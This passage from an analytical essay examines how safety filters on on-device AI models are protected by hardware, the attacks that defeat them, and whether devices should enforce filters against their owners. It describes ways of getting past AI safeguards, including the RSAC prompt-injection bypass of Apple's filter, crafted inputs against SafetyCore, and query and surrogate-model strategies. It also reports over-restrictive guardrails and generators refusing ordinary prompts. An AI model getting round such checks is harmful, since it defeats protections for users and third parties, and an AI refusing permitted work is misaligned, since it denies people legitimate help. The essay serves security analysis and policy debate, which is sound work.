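1. ByteDance authenticates the phone before sending it a model, so that only approved hardware receives one.
2. The TEE decrypts the model with a key that the phone already holds.
3. The phone encrypts the model again with hardware-based encryption and stores it.
4. When the assistant needs the model, the phone decrypts it and loads it while a separate service monitors the system's integrity.
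5. If the phone detects an attempted attack by privileged software, it refuses to decrypt or load the model.

One of the models on the Doubao phone checks the inputs and outputs of local inference for safety and compliance. The phone is the only product here whose maker describes hardware protection for a set of models that includes a safety filter.

The protection resembles sealing, except that ByteDance's phone has to detect the attack first, while sealing works even if an alteration goes unnoticed. ByteDance doesn't explain how the phone detects attacks or where the monitoring service runs.

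Phala's introduction states that the TEE isolates the models from the rest of the operating system, which goes further than the whitepaper. In the whitepaper, the TEE handles keys and decryption, and the phone then loads the decrypted model into an "inference framework". The whitepaper doesn't state that this framework runs in the TEE. If it runs under Android, a compromised kernel could change the filter's weights or its verdict after loading. ByteDance mentions remote attestation only as a long-term plan for its servers.

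ByteDance also depends on another company's root of trust. Caixin's *ByteDance in Talks With Smartphone Makers to Embed AI Assistant* (2025) reports that ByteDance doesn't make its own phones and that its assistant needs the manufacturer's authorisation for deep system access. ZTE presumably controls the signing keys for the Nubia's start-up software, so a filter from ByteDance can be no more secure than ZTE's boot chain.

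### A filter inside a browser

Chromium is the open-source project behind Google's Chrome. Its *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* tells developers that they can't prevent people from seeing a model's weights or predictions on the devices where Chrome runs. The project's main security goals are to stop attackers from running their own code and to stop websites from reading each other's data.

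That position concerns confidentiality, but it also matters for a filter's integrity. A browser can't make sure a generator runs only with its filter if users can copy the generator's weights, and users who see a classifier's predictions can practise evading it. Since a browser is an ordinary program, a laptop's owner can normally change its files, including the filter's.

Chrome delivers models and other parts of the browser through its Component Updater. If the updater can verify where a model came from, Chromium treats the model as being as safe as the rest of Chrome's code. Like signature checks elsewhere, this protects users from tampered downloads. It isn't meant to stop users from changing their own copies.

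Chromium recommends filtering a model's output for inappropriate material "where possible", but it doesn't allow developers to rely on a model to make untrusted data safe for the rest of the browser. It assumes that anyone who controls any part of a model's input controls all of its output, including the verdict if the model is a classifier. A filter in Chrome can therefore reduce how often people see harmful text, but the browser's security can't depend on it.

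### A downloaded model on a laptop

These companies decide whether their products include a filter, but the user decides when running an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Willison has run Qwen 3.8, a model with 27 billion parameters, on a laptop. At 4 bits per weight, a model of that size takes up about 13.5 GB, which fits in the memory of a well-equipped laptop.

Secure boot does not affect this arrangement. It checks the operating system, which then runs whatever program the user chooses and treats the weights as ordinary data. The user can install a classifier such as Llama Guard beside the generator, change its threshold, or leave it out, without hacking any software or getting anyone else's approval.

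Microsoft offers classifiers and a default blocklist with its own Windows models. It advises developers, including those who choose a public model, to read the model's documentation, test the model and add content filters. Following this advice protects an app's ordinary users, but someone who runs the model directly avoids the app's filters.

Open-weight models also limit what device makers' filters can achieve. In the Apple forum thread, one developer was considering using a downloaded model as a fallback whenever Apple's guardrails rejected a user's journal entry. Stronger hardware protection for Apple's classifier wouldn't affect that app, because the fallback request would never go through Apple's framework.

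In the table, "not documented" means that the company hasn't described the protection in the sources listed. It may still exist.

| Product | Boot check covering the filter | Where the filter runs | Who can switch it off | Remote attestation of the filter | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Foundation Models framework | Not documented | On the device; isolation not documented | The app's developer, for plain text | Not documented | Apple, 2025; Apple, 2026 |
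| Google's AICore with Gemini Nano | Not documented | In an Android system service | No switch documented | Not documented | Zhang and Couque, October 2024 |
| Microsoft's Phi Silica | Not documented | In Windows; isolation not documented | The app's developer can relax it, but the most severe content stays blocked | Not documented | Microsoft and Microsoft, undated |
| HarmBlock | Not documented | On the device; isolation not documented | Not documented; the surrounding phone or app decides the response | Not documented | SafeToNet, July 2026 |
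| Doubao phone | ByteDance claims an integrity check when models load, without details | On the device; the TEE handles keys, but ByteDance doesn't place inference there | Not documented | Not for the phone; a long-term plan for servers | Phala, December 2025 |
| A filter in Chrome | None described; the updater can verify a model's origin | In the browser | Anyone who can change the browser's files | Not documented | Chromium, undated |
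| Open-weight model on a laptop | None by default | In an ordinary program, if the user installs a filter | The user | None by default | General case |

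## What can still defeat a hardware-protected filter?

A phone with every protection described so far could still release a forbidden answer if someone breaks the hardware protection, or if the classifier is intact but makes a mistake. Breaking the hardware usually takes skill and possession of the phone, while exploiting a mistake may require only typing a prompt.

### Flaws in fixed boot code

The boot ROM starts the chain of checks, so an attacker who controls it can start the phone with any software. In June 2026 the security firm Paradigm Shift published a boot ROM flaw, which it calls usbliter8, in two generations of Apple chips. MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026) reports that exploiting the flaw lets a phone boot unsigned software. The owner could then avoid a filter on the signed system volume by starting an operating system that doesn't contain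 it.

The attacker needs the phone in hand, so remote malware can't use the flaw. The flaw affects the iPhone XS through the iPhone 11, and Sims also lists several Apple Watches and the HomePod mini speaker in *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* confirms that no operating system update can fully correct it. Apple's A14 and later chips don't have the flaw.

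The iPhone 11 will get Apple's updates for at least another year, but it is too old to run Apple's on-device model, so the flaw doesn't expose that model's filter. It would expose a filter that an app developer shipped with a smaller model. An earlier boot ROM flaw, published in 2019, affected the iPhone 4S through the iPhone X, and people later used it to get around the security chips in some Macs.

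Apple's Secure Enclave starts separately from the main processor, and usbliter8 doesn't compromise it directly. A phone maker could keep a generator's sealing key in a similar security processor. But the key would protect the filter only if the security processor received an accurate measurement of the main processor's software, and a compromised boot ROM could supply a false one.

### Flaws in TEE software

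A phone maker can replace faulty TEE software, but someone may have copied the keys by then. Donjon, the security team at cryptocurrency hardware wallet maker Ledger, plugged Nothing's CMF Phone 1 into a laptop and broke its protection within 45 seconds, according to Android Authority's *Security researchers broke into a MediaTek-powered Nothing phone in just 45 seconds*. The team recovered the PIN and decrypted the storage without starting Android.

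The flaw affects phones that have both a MediaTek processor and a TEE made by Trustonic. TechRadar's *Smartphones were never designed to be vaults* estimates that these make up roughly one in four Android phones. MediaTek sent a fix to phone makers in January 2026, two months before the public disclosure. Because an update can fix the flaw, the faulty code can't be in the boot ROM. It may be in the start-up software that loads the TEE rather than in the TEE itself.

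TechRadar reports that the attack extracts the phone's root cryptographic keys. If a phone maker had derived a generator's sealing key from those keys, an attacker could compute the genuine filter's key and decrypt the generator without the filter. An update would stop further extractions but wouldn't change a key already copied.

Android's DICE design can limit this damage because repaired firmware gets new secrets. An attacker who copied the old secrets can't work out the new ones without the device secret. The phone could then seal its generator again under a new key. This doesn't help if the attacker has already copied the decrypted weights, or if the flaw is in the boot ROM and exposes the device secret itself.

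Android Authority notes that iPhones, Google's Pixels and many phones with Qualcomm's Snapdragon chips keep sensitive information in a separate security processor. That processor could protect the sealing key, though it couldn't run the classifier.

### Side channels

A chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions vary with the numbers it multiplies. *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work that recovered a model's weights from these signals on NVIDIA's Jetson boards, and even on an AMD accelerator that stored its weights encrypted. The attacker needs physical access while the model runs. Those are commercial boards rather than phones, and a phone's NPU shares its chip with many other components, which may make its signals harder to separate.

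A side channel that reveals weights doesn't alter a verdict, so it matters mainly for the generator.

Kurian and colleagues reduce the leak through training, so a developer could deliver their defence as an update. They train several interchangeable versions of each layer, and each time the device runs the model, it picks one version of each layer at random. V versions of each of L layers give V^L combinations, so three versions of ten layers give 59,049.

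To measure the leak, they compare signals recorded while the model processes one fixed input with signals recorded for random inputs:

t = (μ_f − μ_r) / √(σ_f²/N_f + σ_r²/N_r)

Here μ is the average signal, σ² its variance and N the number of recordings, with f for fixed and r for random. A t above 4.5 counts as a detectable leak. Random layer versions leave the averages unchanged and increase the variance, which lowers t.

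Suppose the averages differ by 1, both variances are 10, and the attacker makes 1,000 recordings of each kind. Then t is about 7.1. If the defence raises both variances to 40, t falls to 3.5, which is low enough to pass the test. But an attacker who makes 4,000 recordings of each kind raises t back to 7.1. So the defence quadruples the number of recordings the attacker needs, and a phone's owner can leave equipment recording overnight.

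On Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator chip, the strongest setting brought most of a network below 4.5 and changed accuracy by less than 1%. Model size and running time grow in proportion to the number of versions. This is manageable for a small classifier, but the generator is the model that needs to be kept secret, and doubling an 8 GB generator would be impractical on most phones.

### Induced faults

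Someone with the right equipment can make a chip skip or garble an instruction, for example with an electromagnetic pulse. If the instruction belongs to a security check, the check may pass when it should fail. Ledger says its team tried this on the boot ROM, or start-up code, of MediaTek's Dimensity 7300 because a boot ROM contains far less code than an operating system and so offers few software flaws.

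Particle.news' *Ledger Discloses Unpatchable Boot-ROM Flaw in MediaTek Dimensity 7300* reports that the team gained control at the processor's most privileged level, above the TEE. Each try took about a second and succeeded 0.1% to 1% of the time. An attacker would therefore have a 95% chance of at least one success after about five minutes (300 tries) at the 1% rate, or about 50 minutes at the 0.1% rate.

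No update can repair the affected chips. MediaTek replied that such attacks are out of scope for a consumer chip, so it doesn't promise to protect a filter on that chip against an owner with a laboratory. Sims mentions that a voltage disturbance similarly defeated the boot ROM of Microsoft's Xbox One, a game console long thought unhackable.

### Physical access to memory and stolen signing keys

A region controller checks requests that pass through the chip, so it can't stop equipment attached directly to the memory. In 2008, Halderman and colleagues showed that laptop memory keeps its contents for a short time after the power goes off, and they recovered disk-encryption keys from it. The attack requires a laptop that is running or has just been turned off. It reads data rather than changing it, so it threatens the generator's secrecy more than the classifier's integrity. An update can shorten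 the exposure, for example by clearing memory at start-up, but a full fix requires hardware that encrypts everything it writes to memory.

An attacker with a stolen signing key doesn't need to break anything on the device. In 2023, extortionists published files stolen from the computer maker MSI. Security researchers found private keys among them, including some for Boot Guard, Intel's check on the first firmware a laptop runs. An attacker with one of these keys still needs a way to write altered firmware to the laptop, but the laptop then accepts it as genuine. Boot Guard compares keys with a hash stored permanently in the laptop's fuses, so an update can't make the laptop reject the stolen key.

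| Failure | Case | Access needed | Devices affected | Can an update repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed boot code | usbliter8, 2026 | The device in hand | iPhone XS to iPhone 11, some watches and a speaker | No |
| TEE, or the software that loads it | MediaTek with Trustonic, 2026 | The phone and a USB connection | About a quarter of Android phones | Yes, except for keys already copied |
| Side channel | NVIDIA and AMD accelerators | The device while it runs, and measuring equipment | Several boards; phones less clear | Partly, with specially trained weights |
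| Induced fault | MediaTek Dimensity 7300 | The phone and laboratory equipment | Phones with that chip | No |
| Physical access to memory | Laptops, 2008 | A laptop running or just switched off | Laptops with unencrypted memory | Partly |
| Stolen signing key | MSI, 2023 | A way to write firmware | Models that trust the key | No, if the fuses hold the key's hash |

### One flaw in millions of devices

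Finding a boot ROM flaw may take experts months, but they have to do it only once. Paradigm Shift published working code with its findings, so the next person needs only a phone and cheap equipment. If using such a flaw takes ten minutes, one person would need 19 years of non-stop work to open a million phones, which limits what a thief or spy could do. But a million owners who want to remove the filters from their own phones could all do it in the same ten minutes.

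An attack that requires laboratory equipment spreads more slowly, because it has to be repeated on each phone. A repair shop could offer it as a service, but most owners wouldn't bother.

This only holds if breaking into one phone gives the attacker nothing that works on others. If all phones of the same model shared a sealing key, one laboratory session could unlock the generator on every one of them. If each phone has its own key, the attacker has to start again on the next phone. But attackers can still share their method or publish the generator's decrypted weights.

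Per-device keys also make revocation possible. A server that checks attestation reports can keep a list of keys it no longer accepts. If someone extracts one phone's key and uses it to make a thousand unfiltered devices look genuine, the developer may notice that many devices share the same key and refuse it. Those devices and the original phone then lose service, but other phones are unaffected.

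Revocation works badly against a flaw shared by every phone with the same chip. When anyone can extract the key from any iPhone 11, the server has no list of bad keys, and the developer has to either trust every phone with that chip or refuse them all, including those whose owners never tampered with the filter. If a firmware update can repair the flaw, the server can instead require a report showing the repaired firmware, and honest owners need only install the update.

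Revocation also can't reach a phone that already has the generator and stays offline, unless the key to the generator expires.

### When the hardware works and the classifier is wrong

A TEE protects a classifier from tampering but doesn't correct its mistakes. If the classifier allows a certain dangerous prompt, the TEE will compute the same wrong score for that prompt every time.

Researchers have used crafted inputs to fool the filters in two products. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) recovered the image classifier that Android's SafetyCore uses and made images that it misjudged. RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* reports that crafted inputs passed the filters around Apple's on-device model in 76% of trials with 100 random prompts.

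RSAC, which runs a large security conference, told Apple about the problem in October 2025. RSAC reports that Apple has since hardened the affected systems in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4, but doesn't give a new success rate for the attack. El Español's *Los expertos dejan en ridículo a Apple* (2026) dates both updates to March 2026. RSAC has seen no sign that attackers used the weakness.

In RSAC's scenario, an attacker plants the text in something that an app passes to the model, so the device's owner is the victim. RSAC estimated that between 100,000 and a million people already used apps that the attack could affect. The damage depends on what each app can access, such as health records in a fitness app. A hostile owner could also type the same kind of input directly.

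Both filters ran exactly as their makers shipped them, so stronger integrity protection would not have changed either result, although hiding SafetyCore's weights might have slowed the attack on it.

### Does it help to keep the weights secret?

An argument for keeping the classifier's weights secret is that an attacker with a copy can calculate how each part of an input affects the score, instead of having to try inputs and observe the results. In the experiment on mobile models mentioned earlier, attackers with access to the models' internals succeeded almost nine times as often as attackers without it.

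Ordinary encryption won't keep the weights from a determined owner. Guyomard and colleagues point out that someone with privileged access can capture an encrypted model when the phone loads it. Running the classifier in a TEE prevents this. If the developer already uses a TEE for integrity, keeping the weights secret adds little overhead, roughly the time to decrypt a small file.

But owners can query a hidden classifier as often as they like. At the 135 milliseconds per prompt that Nakka and colleagues measured, a phone could answer 640,000 queries a day. The attack on an Android malware detector that needed 77 queries on average would take about ten seconds at that speed. The developer can slow such attacks, but not stop them, by returning only "allowed" or "blocked" instead of a score, so that each answer reveals less.

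An attacker can also develop misleading inputs on a similar model before trying them on the hidden one. The survey by Huang and colleagues lists five works that exploit the similarity between models, more than for any other kind of adversarial attack it covers. Developers often adapt a public model, and an input that misleads the public model may also mislead the adapted one. Llama Guard and other public classifiers could serve as stand-ins. If no similar model is available, an attacker could record the hidden classifier's outputs for many prompts and train a copy on them, much as MobileGrail's developers trained their small model on a larger one's outputs.

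RSAC's researchers bypassed Apple's filter with a prompt injection attack, even though they found no way for users or apps to read the weights of Apple's model. Apple doesn't disclose how its filtering works, which may have slowed them, but 9to5Mac's *Researchers detail how a prompt injection attack bypassed Apple Intelligence protections* reports that they succeeded without being certain of the details.

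Keeping the classifier secret also makes it harder for outsiders to audit. Meta published the rise in false alarms that compression caused in French, but a company that hides its classifier may keep such results to itself. Outsiders can still measure error rates by sending prompts, but they can't inspect the weights, for example to look for a hidden trigger that makes the classifier approve anything. To reduce this problem, a developer could give the weights to a few auditors under a confidentiality agreement and publish a hash of them, so that anyone could confirm that phones run the version the auditors saw.

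Saltzer and Schroeder advised that a protection mechanism shouldn't depend on attackers' ignorance of its design. They preferred to rely on keys, which are easier to protect and replace. A classifier's weights make a poor key, because each answer it gives reveals a little about them, and every phone has the same weights. It seems reasonable to hide the weights where a TEE makes that easy, but unwise to accept a weaker classifier or less outside testing to do so.

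### Limiting queries, varying classifiers and updating faster

Some of these objections have partial answers. Most directly, the TEE could limit queries with a counter that the operating system can't change. Counting only blocked prompts would bother honest users least. With a false alarm rate of 1%, someone who sends 50 harmless prompts a day would almost never reach a limit of 20 blocks a day. An attacker whose prompts are mostly blocked would need four days to make 77 attempts and almost 14 years to make 100,000.

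The counter that enforces the daily limit has to survive restarts and restored backups, so it belongs in the same protected storage as the minimum version number. It also needs a clock that the owner can't move forward. Unless each app has its own limit, a malicious app could use up the day's allowance and leave the owner without an assistant. The limit applies to each phone separately, so an attacker with ten phones gets ten times the allowance. The limit does nothing if the weights are public or a good stand-in exists, because the attacker can practise elsewhere and use the real phone only for a final test.

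#### Different classifiers on different phones

Guyomard and colleagues note that all Android devices share SafetyCore's model, so an image that misleads it on one phone misleads it on all of them. A developer could instead train k versions of a classifier and spread them evenly across phones. If an input made for one version misleads each of the others with probability q, the share of phones it works on is

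1/k + (1 − 1/k) · q

With ten versions, the input works on 37% of phones if q = 0.3 and on 91% if q = 0.9. In the second case, the developer gains almost no protection from training and testing ten classifiers. Research on similar models suggests that q can be high, especially if all ten versions learn from the same data. Kurian and colleagues' interchangeable layers probably wouldn't help, because they trained those versions to give the same answers.

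Giving devices different versions of the filter protects people who receive a harmful image or a planted instruction, since the sender can't tell which version the recipient has. It does much less against hostile owners, who can test every attempt on their own device. Two people could also send the same harmless prompt and only one would get an answer.

#### Retraining and updates

Retraining is better at correcting whole families of mistakes than individual ones. Majhi and colleagues' Gemma classifier improved sharply once its training data included all nine collections of attacks. But Guyomard and colleagues argue that teaching a model to recognise one crafted image leaves it open to countless variants. Training on many crafted images helps more, though it often makes the model worse at ordinary ones. They worked with images, and add that crafting inputs is harder for text because an attacker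 can't change a word by a tiny amount.

Even an imperfect update can help, because inputs crafted for one version may not work on the next. Suppose every update defeats all the old inputs, updates arrive every U days, and an attacker needs A days to find a new input. The attacker then has a working input for (U − A)/U of the time, if U is larger than A. If A is a week and U is 150 days, close to the time between RSAC's report and Apple's release, that share is 95%. With an update every two weeks, it falls to 50%. A classifier that the developer can update separately from the operating system therefore has an advantage.

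For a hostile owner who refuses updates, U has no limit unless the developer makes the generator's key expire.

Fast updates also leave less time for testing. The health app in the earlier forum post, *Foundation Models*, had worked reliably since early 2026, but the generator began refusing all its prompts after the second test version of iOS 27. A hurried classifier update could cause the same problem, and rollback protection would make the update harder to undo.

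## Should a device enforce a filter against its owner?

A generator key that expires would make even an unwilling owner accept new filters. The debate over whether a maker should use that power over someone who has paid for the device predates generative models. Engineers and campaigners argued over it in the early 2000s, when PC makers began adding security chips, and again in 2021, when Apple planned to search photos on iPhones.

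### Harm to other people

The usual reason for overruling an owner is to prevent harm to others. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is the clearest case. In November 2026 the International Justice Mission, an anti-trafficking charity, called for phones, tablets and laptops that can't make or display CSAM. LBC's *Block child sex abuse images on all devices sold in Britain* lists the former minister Jess Phillips and the Conservative peer Lord Nash among the supporters. It also cites an Internet Watch Foundation finding that 73% of the material the foundation analysed in 2025 was not made by the children themselves and probably came from adults' devices. A filter that any adult can switch off wouldn't stop those adults.

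Generators add another kind of victim, the person whose photograph someone turns into a fake nude. US senators Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Luján wrote to Apple, Google and Meta about apps that do this. According to UA.News' *US senators rebuke Apple and Google over weak child protection*, researchers posing as 13-year-old boys found 135 such apps in Apple's and Google's stores. The companies removed them, but copies already on phones kept working.

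Those apps don't depend on the phone's built-in generator, so a locked filter on it wouldn't have affected them. Harm to others therefore justifies locking the filter on a built-in model only if that model lets people do damage they couldn't easily do with a downloaded one. A text model of 3 billion parameters probably doesn't, though a much stronger model whose weights had never leaked would be more likely to.

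### Children, and the maker's duty

Children usually don't own the phones they use, so protecting them doesn't always require overruling the owner. The National Crime Agency, which leads Britain's work against organised crime, supports blocking on the device because it can prevent an abusive image from being created. SafeToNet's *Why Protection Belongs Inside the Device* adds that apps can be deleted and that a determined twelve-year-old can get around settings "in about four minutes". SafeToNet sells such a filter, but the weaknesses it describes are real.

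A phone can't treat children differently without identifying which users are children. The Straits Times' *Britain to make Apple, Google block nude images on kids’ devices* (2026) reports that the campaign group Big Brother Watch calls protecting children a "noble goal" but objects to digital identity checks for everyone else.

Others start from the company's responsibility for what it sells. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, argues that the two companies profit from these apps and won't do enough without outside pressure. Apple told the senators that some developers add forbidden features after it has approved an app. A phone maker has less of an excuse for its own generator, which it chose and installed for people who may never have asked for it. The maker's responsibility is a good reason to ship a working filter that malware can't remove, but a weaker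 reason to stop an adult from removing it on purpose, because that is the adult's choice rather than the maker's.

### The trusted-computing debate

In 2002 Microsoft announced Palladium, a plan to run programs in protected memory on PCs, while an industry alliance was developing the TPM. Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, responded in *Can You Trust Your Computer?* (2002) by calling the idea "treacherous computing", because the machine would obey companies instead of its user. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security engineer (not the Anderson of the 1972 report), warned in his *Trusted Computing FAQ* (2003) that a mechanism built to stop people copying films could also lock them into one company's software and support censorship.

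David Safford of IBM replied to critics that owners could turn the TPM off and that its designers hadn't built it to resist an owner with physical access. He was right about the TPM, which records what software runs but doesn't block any of it. But the critics were worried about where the technology would lead, and an iPhone today gives its owner no supported way to boot another operating system.

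Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, took a position between them in *Trusted Computing: Promise and Risk* (2003). He accepted that protected memory and sealed storage could help owners, but he objected to remote attestation because a distant company could use it to refuse service to anyone running software it disliked. He proposed an "owner override", which would let a person sitting at the computer choose to send a report that didn't match the computer's real software. Malware couldn't trigger the override, so the owner would still learn of hidden changes.

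Schoen's override would keep a safety filter's protection against malware, but the device could no longer enforce the filter against its owner. The owner would have the final say over the phone's report that the filter is present, so a server couldn't rely on that report before sending the generator's key. No design can give the owner that control and also let the developer rely on the report, so someone has to decide whether the hardware should serve the owner or the developer.

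#### Research and repair

Enforcement also hinders people who examine filters for good reasons. If Google had kept SafetyCore's weights in a TEE, Guyomard and colleagues would have found them much harder to recover. Some outside research would still be possible, since RSAC's test of Apple's filter needed only prompts. Apple lends specially unlocked iPhones to security researchers, which partly answers the objection, though Apple chooses who gets one.

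Enforcement can also make a device harder to repair and keep updated. A generator sealed to one chip's secret won't run after a repair shop replaces that chip, unless the maker supplies a new copy. When a maker stops updating a phone, an owner who can't unlock it can't install an operating system that someone else maintains.

### The dispute over scanning

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos bound for its iCloud storage with a list of fingerprints of known CSAM. After about 30 matches, Apple's staff would review the pictures and report the account to a US child-protection centre. In response, fourteen security researchers, including Ross Anderson, argued in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021) that once phones can search private files, a government can demand additions to the list, and that users cannot know what is on it.

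Apple promised to refuse such demands and to use only fingerprints that child-safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions had supplied. It later dropped the plan, according to PhoneArena's *Proposal would force Apple and Google to block explicit images*. In a 2023 letter defending that decision, Apple wrote that scanning for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

Unlike Apple's scheme, a generator's filter can block an output without reporting anyone. If the filter makes a mistake, the user loses an answer, whereas a mistake in Apple's scheme could have exposed someone's photos to a reviewer and their name to the police. The filter also doesn't need to search a photo library, because it checks only the user's request and the model's output.

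Britain's plan for nude images, described below, falls between the two. It would check private pictures but report nothing. Shabana Mahmood (2026), then Home Secretary, promised "no data collection, no monitoring and no reporting". Big Brother Watch nevertheless calls device-level scanning "spyware" and worries that it could later be repurposed for wider surveillance. Hardware can make the promise about reporting more credible. If the classifier runs in an isolated environment with no route to the network and outputs only "allowed" or "blocked", adding reports would require a visible change to the design.

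Hardware protection doesn't address the other half of the objection, that the rules may spread to lawful speech. New weights could make the filter block criticism of a government as easily as instructions for a weapon, and the user would see the same stock refusal. The new weights would have a valid signature, and rollback protection would stop the owner from restoring the older, narrower filter. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Recent Developments Put Online Service Providers In The Firing Line* (2026), a law firm's review, observes that privacy and free expression have become less prominent in Britain's online safety debate since 2023. That is a reason to settle who may change a filter's rules before making it hard to remove, though it doesn't prove that anyone will misuse one.

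### What wrongful blocks look like

Developers' complaints about Apple's local model give some idea of what an owner would have to put up with. Most of the complaints in *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?* concern test versions of iOS 26. One developer was building a camping assistant, which is useful where there is no signal, and reported that the guardrails blocked more than half of the prompts, including questions about purifying water. Another was blocked when asking for the capital of France but got an answer for the capital of Gondor, a fictional country. The next test version fixed that problem. A third found that the guardrails flagged a journal entry about a violent crime against a friend as unsafe.

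An Apple employee apologised "for all the headaches", said the team was working to reduce false alarms, and asked for examples and the phone's language setting, which affects the guardrails. Some problems continued in iOS 27, where a developer reported that identical requests to analyse a song were only sometimes blocked, though that report concerned Apple's cloud model.

The developer who found that the permissive setting didn't cover structured data was building a snooker app. Apple's filter rejected the prompt "Tell me about Judd Trump", a professional player, although the app took its facts from a verified database. *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data* contains no reply from Apple.

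All of those blocks came from the filter. In the health app described in *Foundation Models*, the generator itself refused prompts to summarize a user's own glucose readings and menstrual cycle. A second developer, building a journaling app, described similar refusals on iOS 27 but none on iOS 26. Apple has not replied in this thread either. Only a different generator would have helped these developers.

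People post on such forums when something goes wrong, often while testing unfinished software, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often Apple's filter errs. They do show that a developer can file a complaint and may get a reply, while the person using the app just gets an error message. For now, that person can install an app that uses another model, and an enforced filter is much easier to accept while that remains possible.

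### What governments have proposed or enacted

Britain has gone furthest towards requiring filters in the device itself. On 8 June 2026 the government gave Apple and Google three months to stop children from taking, sharing or viewing nude images. Its announcement, *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images*, covers new and existing phones and tablets and threatens fines. A minister told the House of Lords that a parent handing down a phone need only reset it to turn the protection on, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 9th June 2026* (2026). A phone would therefore treat its user as a child until someone proved otherwise.

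The government judged the companies' offers insufficient. In *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online* (Nandy, 2026), a speech to MPs on 8 September, the Culture Secretary promised primary legislation. The next day, the UK government's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* set out the principles. Blocking must cover the camera and third-party apps and be on by default, and users should be able to turn it off only by passing a robust check that they are adults. The government will reconsider whether it needs a law if the companies act first, but in November it was still preparing one.

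These principles require the protection to make nude images "impossible" for anyone under 18. *Scanning the Screen*, privacyx's commentary on the June plan, calls that a high expectation. No hardware described so far could meet it, because classifiers miss some images and chips have flaws. The principles also don't mention root access or unlocked bootloaders.

An earlier proposal, Lord Nash's Amendment 239A to the Crime and Policing Bill, was more explicit about tampering. It would have required phones and tablets to carry "tamper-proof system software" that is "highly effective" at preventing people from recording, sending or viewing CSAM. The full text, in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), defines CSAM and the devices but not "tamper-proof", so a maker couldn't tell whether the software had to withstand a curious child, an owner with root access or a laboratory.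 The amendment also set a strict privacy rule that the software must be incapable of sending data off the device or identifying the user.

Lord Nash, who told the House that he invests in technology companies, aimed for 99% accuracy and a false alarm rate below 1%. At a rate of 1%, a filter would wrongly block about three pictures a day for someone who looks at 300 harmless ones. In SafeToNet's own test, which covered a broader category of images, HarmBlock met the false alarm target but missed the accuracy target, if accuracy means the share of harmful images caught.

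| Text | Status in late 2026 | What it requires technically |
|---|---|---|
| UK law on nude images | Announced in September; no bill published by mid-November | Blocking in the camera and all apps, on by default, off only after an adult age check |
| Amendment 239A, Crime and Policing Bill | Withdrawn on 2 March 2026 | "Tamper-proof" software against CSAM on phones and tablets; no data leaves the device |
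| California's Digital Age Assurance Act | Enacted; takes effect in 2027 | The operating system collects the user's age and gives apps an age category |
| App store laws in Texas, Alabama, Louisiana and Utah | Texas's took effect in 2026; the others follow in 2027 | App stores give developers the user's age category and a parent's consent |

Lord Nash and other peers also tabled the "tamper-proof" requirement as Amendment 93 to the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill (UK Parliament amendment paper). The American laws, summarised in Legal 500's *The Reach Of State App Store Accountability Laws Expands In 2027* (2026), deal with age signals, not filters. Congress considered bills on minors online in 2026 but passed none, according to National Law Review's *Making Sense of the Major Changes for Minors Online* (2026).

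None of these texts sets a rule for a text generator's safety classifier. But a phone built to satisfy the British principles would contain most of the components needed to enforce such a rule, including a protected classifier, a trusted age setting and system code that acts on the classifier's output.

### Arrangements between full control and full enforcement

An authenticated switch lets an adult turn the filter off while keeping malware and children from doing so, but it doesn't stop an adult who means harm. On a Mac, the Secure Enclave already keeps a signed record of the owner's security level, and a filter could use the same method, with a password and a physical button. Britain's version would also require every adult who wants to use the switch to prove their age to someone. California's law lets apps learn only a user's age category, though the operating system's provider still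 collects the age information.

A lock set by a parent or employer removes the need to check every user, because the person in charge of the device decides for the person who uses it. The lock has to survive a factory reset, or a teenager can remove it by resetting the phone. But many parents never set a lock, which is why the British government wants filters on by default.

Public hashes and outside audits address the fear that a filter will be expanded to block more than it was meant to. Apple planned in 2021 to publish a hash of its fingerprint list with each system release, so that anyone could confirm that all phones used the same list. For a classifier, a new hash shows that the filter has changed but not what it now blocks. Auditors would need the weights and a large set of lawful test prompts, and would have to publish their findings. In *The evangelicals who want to control kids’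 mobile phones*, Muir complains that the British technology is untested and asks who really owns it. An audit could address at least the first point, but it would not let an owner who still objects turn the filter off.

Under one arrangement, the maker lets the owner unlock the bootloader, but the phone will then no longer decrypt the supplied generator, because the sealing key depends on the bootloader being locked. The owner keeps the hardware and can run any other system or model on it.

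| Arrangement | Does the filter hold against malware? | Against a child using the phone? | What can an objecting adult owner do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated switch | Yes | Yes, unless the child has an adult's credentials | Turn the filter off |
| Lock set by a parent or employer | Yes | Yes, if it survives a reset | Leave the lock unset |
| Public hashes and audit | Not by themselves | Not by themselves | See changes and complain |
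| Unlocking that costs the generator | Yes, if unlocking needs someone at the phone | Only if a parent can block unlocking | Leave, without the supplied model |

For a generator's filter, this last arrangement seems the fairest to both sides, because the maker is responsible for the model it supplied while the owner has a claim to control the device. It gives up little safety where comparable models are free to download, and where they aren't, it still keeps the supplied model behind its filter. But unlocking must disable only the generator. If it also disabled the camera or banking apps, it would be impractical for most people.

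Withholding an AI model from unlocked phones wouldn't enforce Britain's plan to filter nude images, because the camera would still work without the model. A government that wanted the rule to hold on every phone would have to forbid unlocking, at least for anyone who hasn't proved their age. Owners would then lose the choice of operating system as well as the choice of filter.
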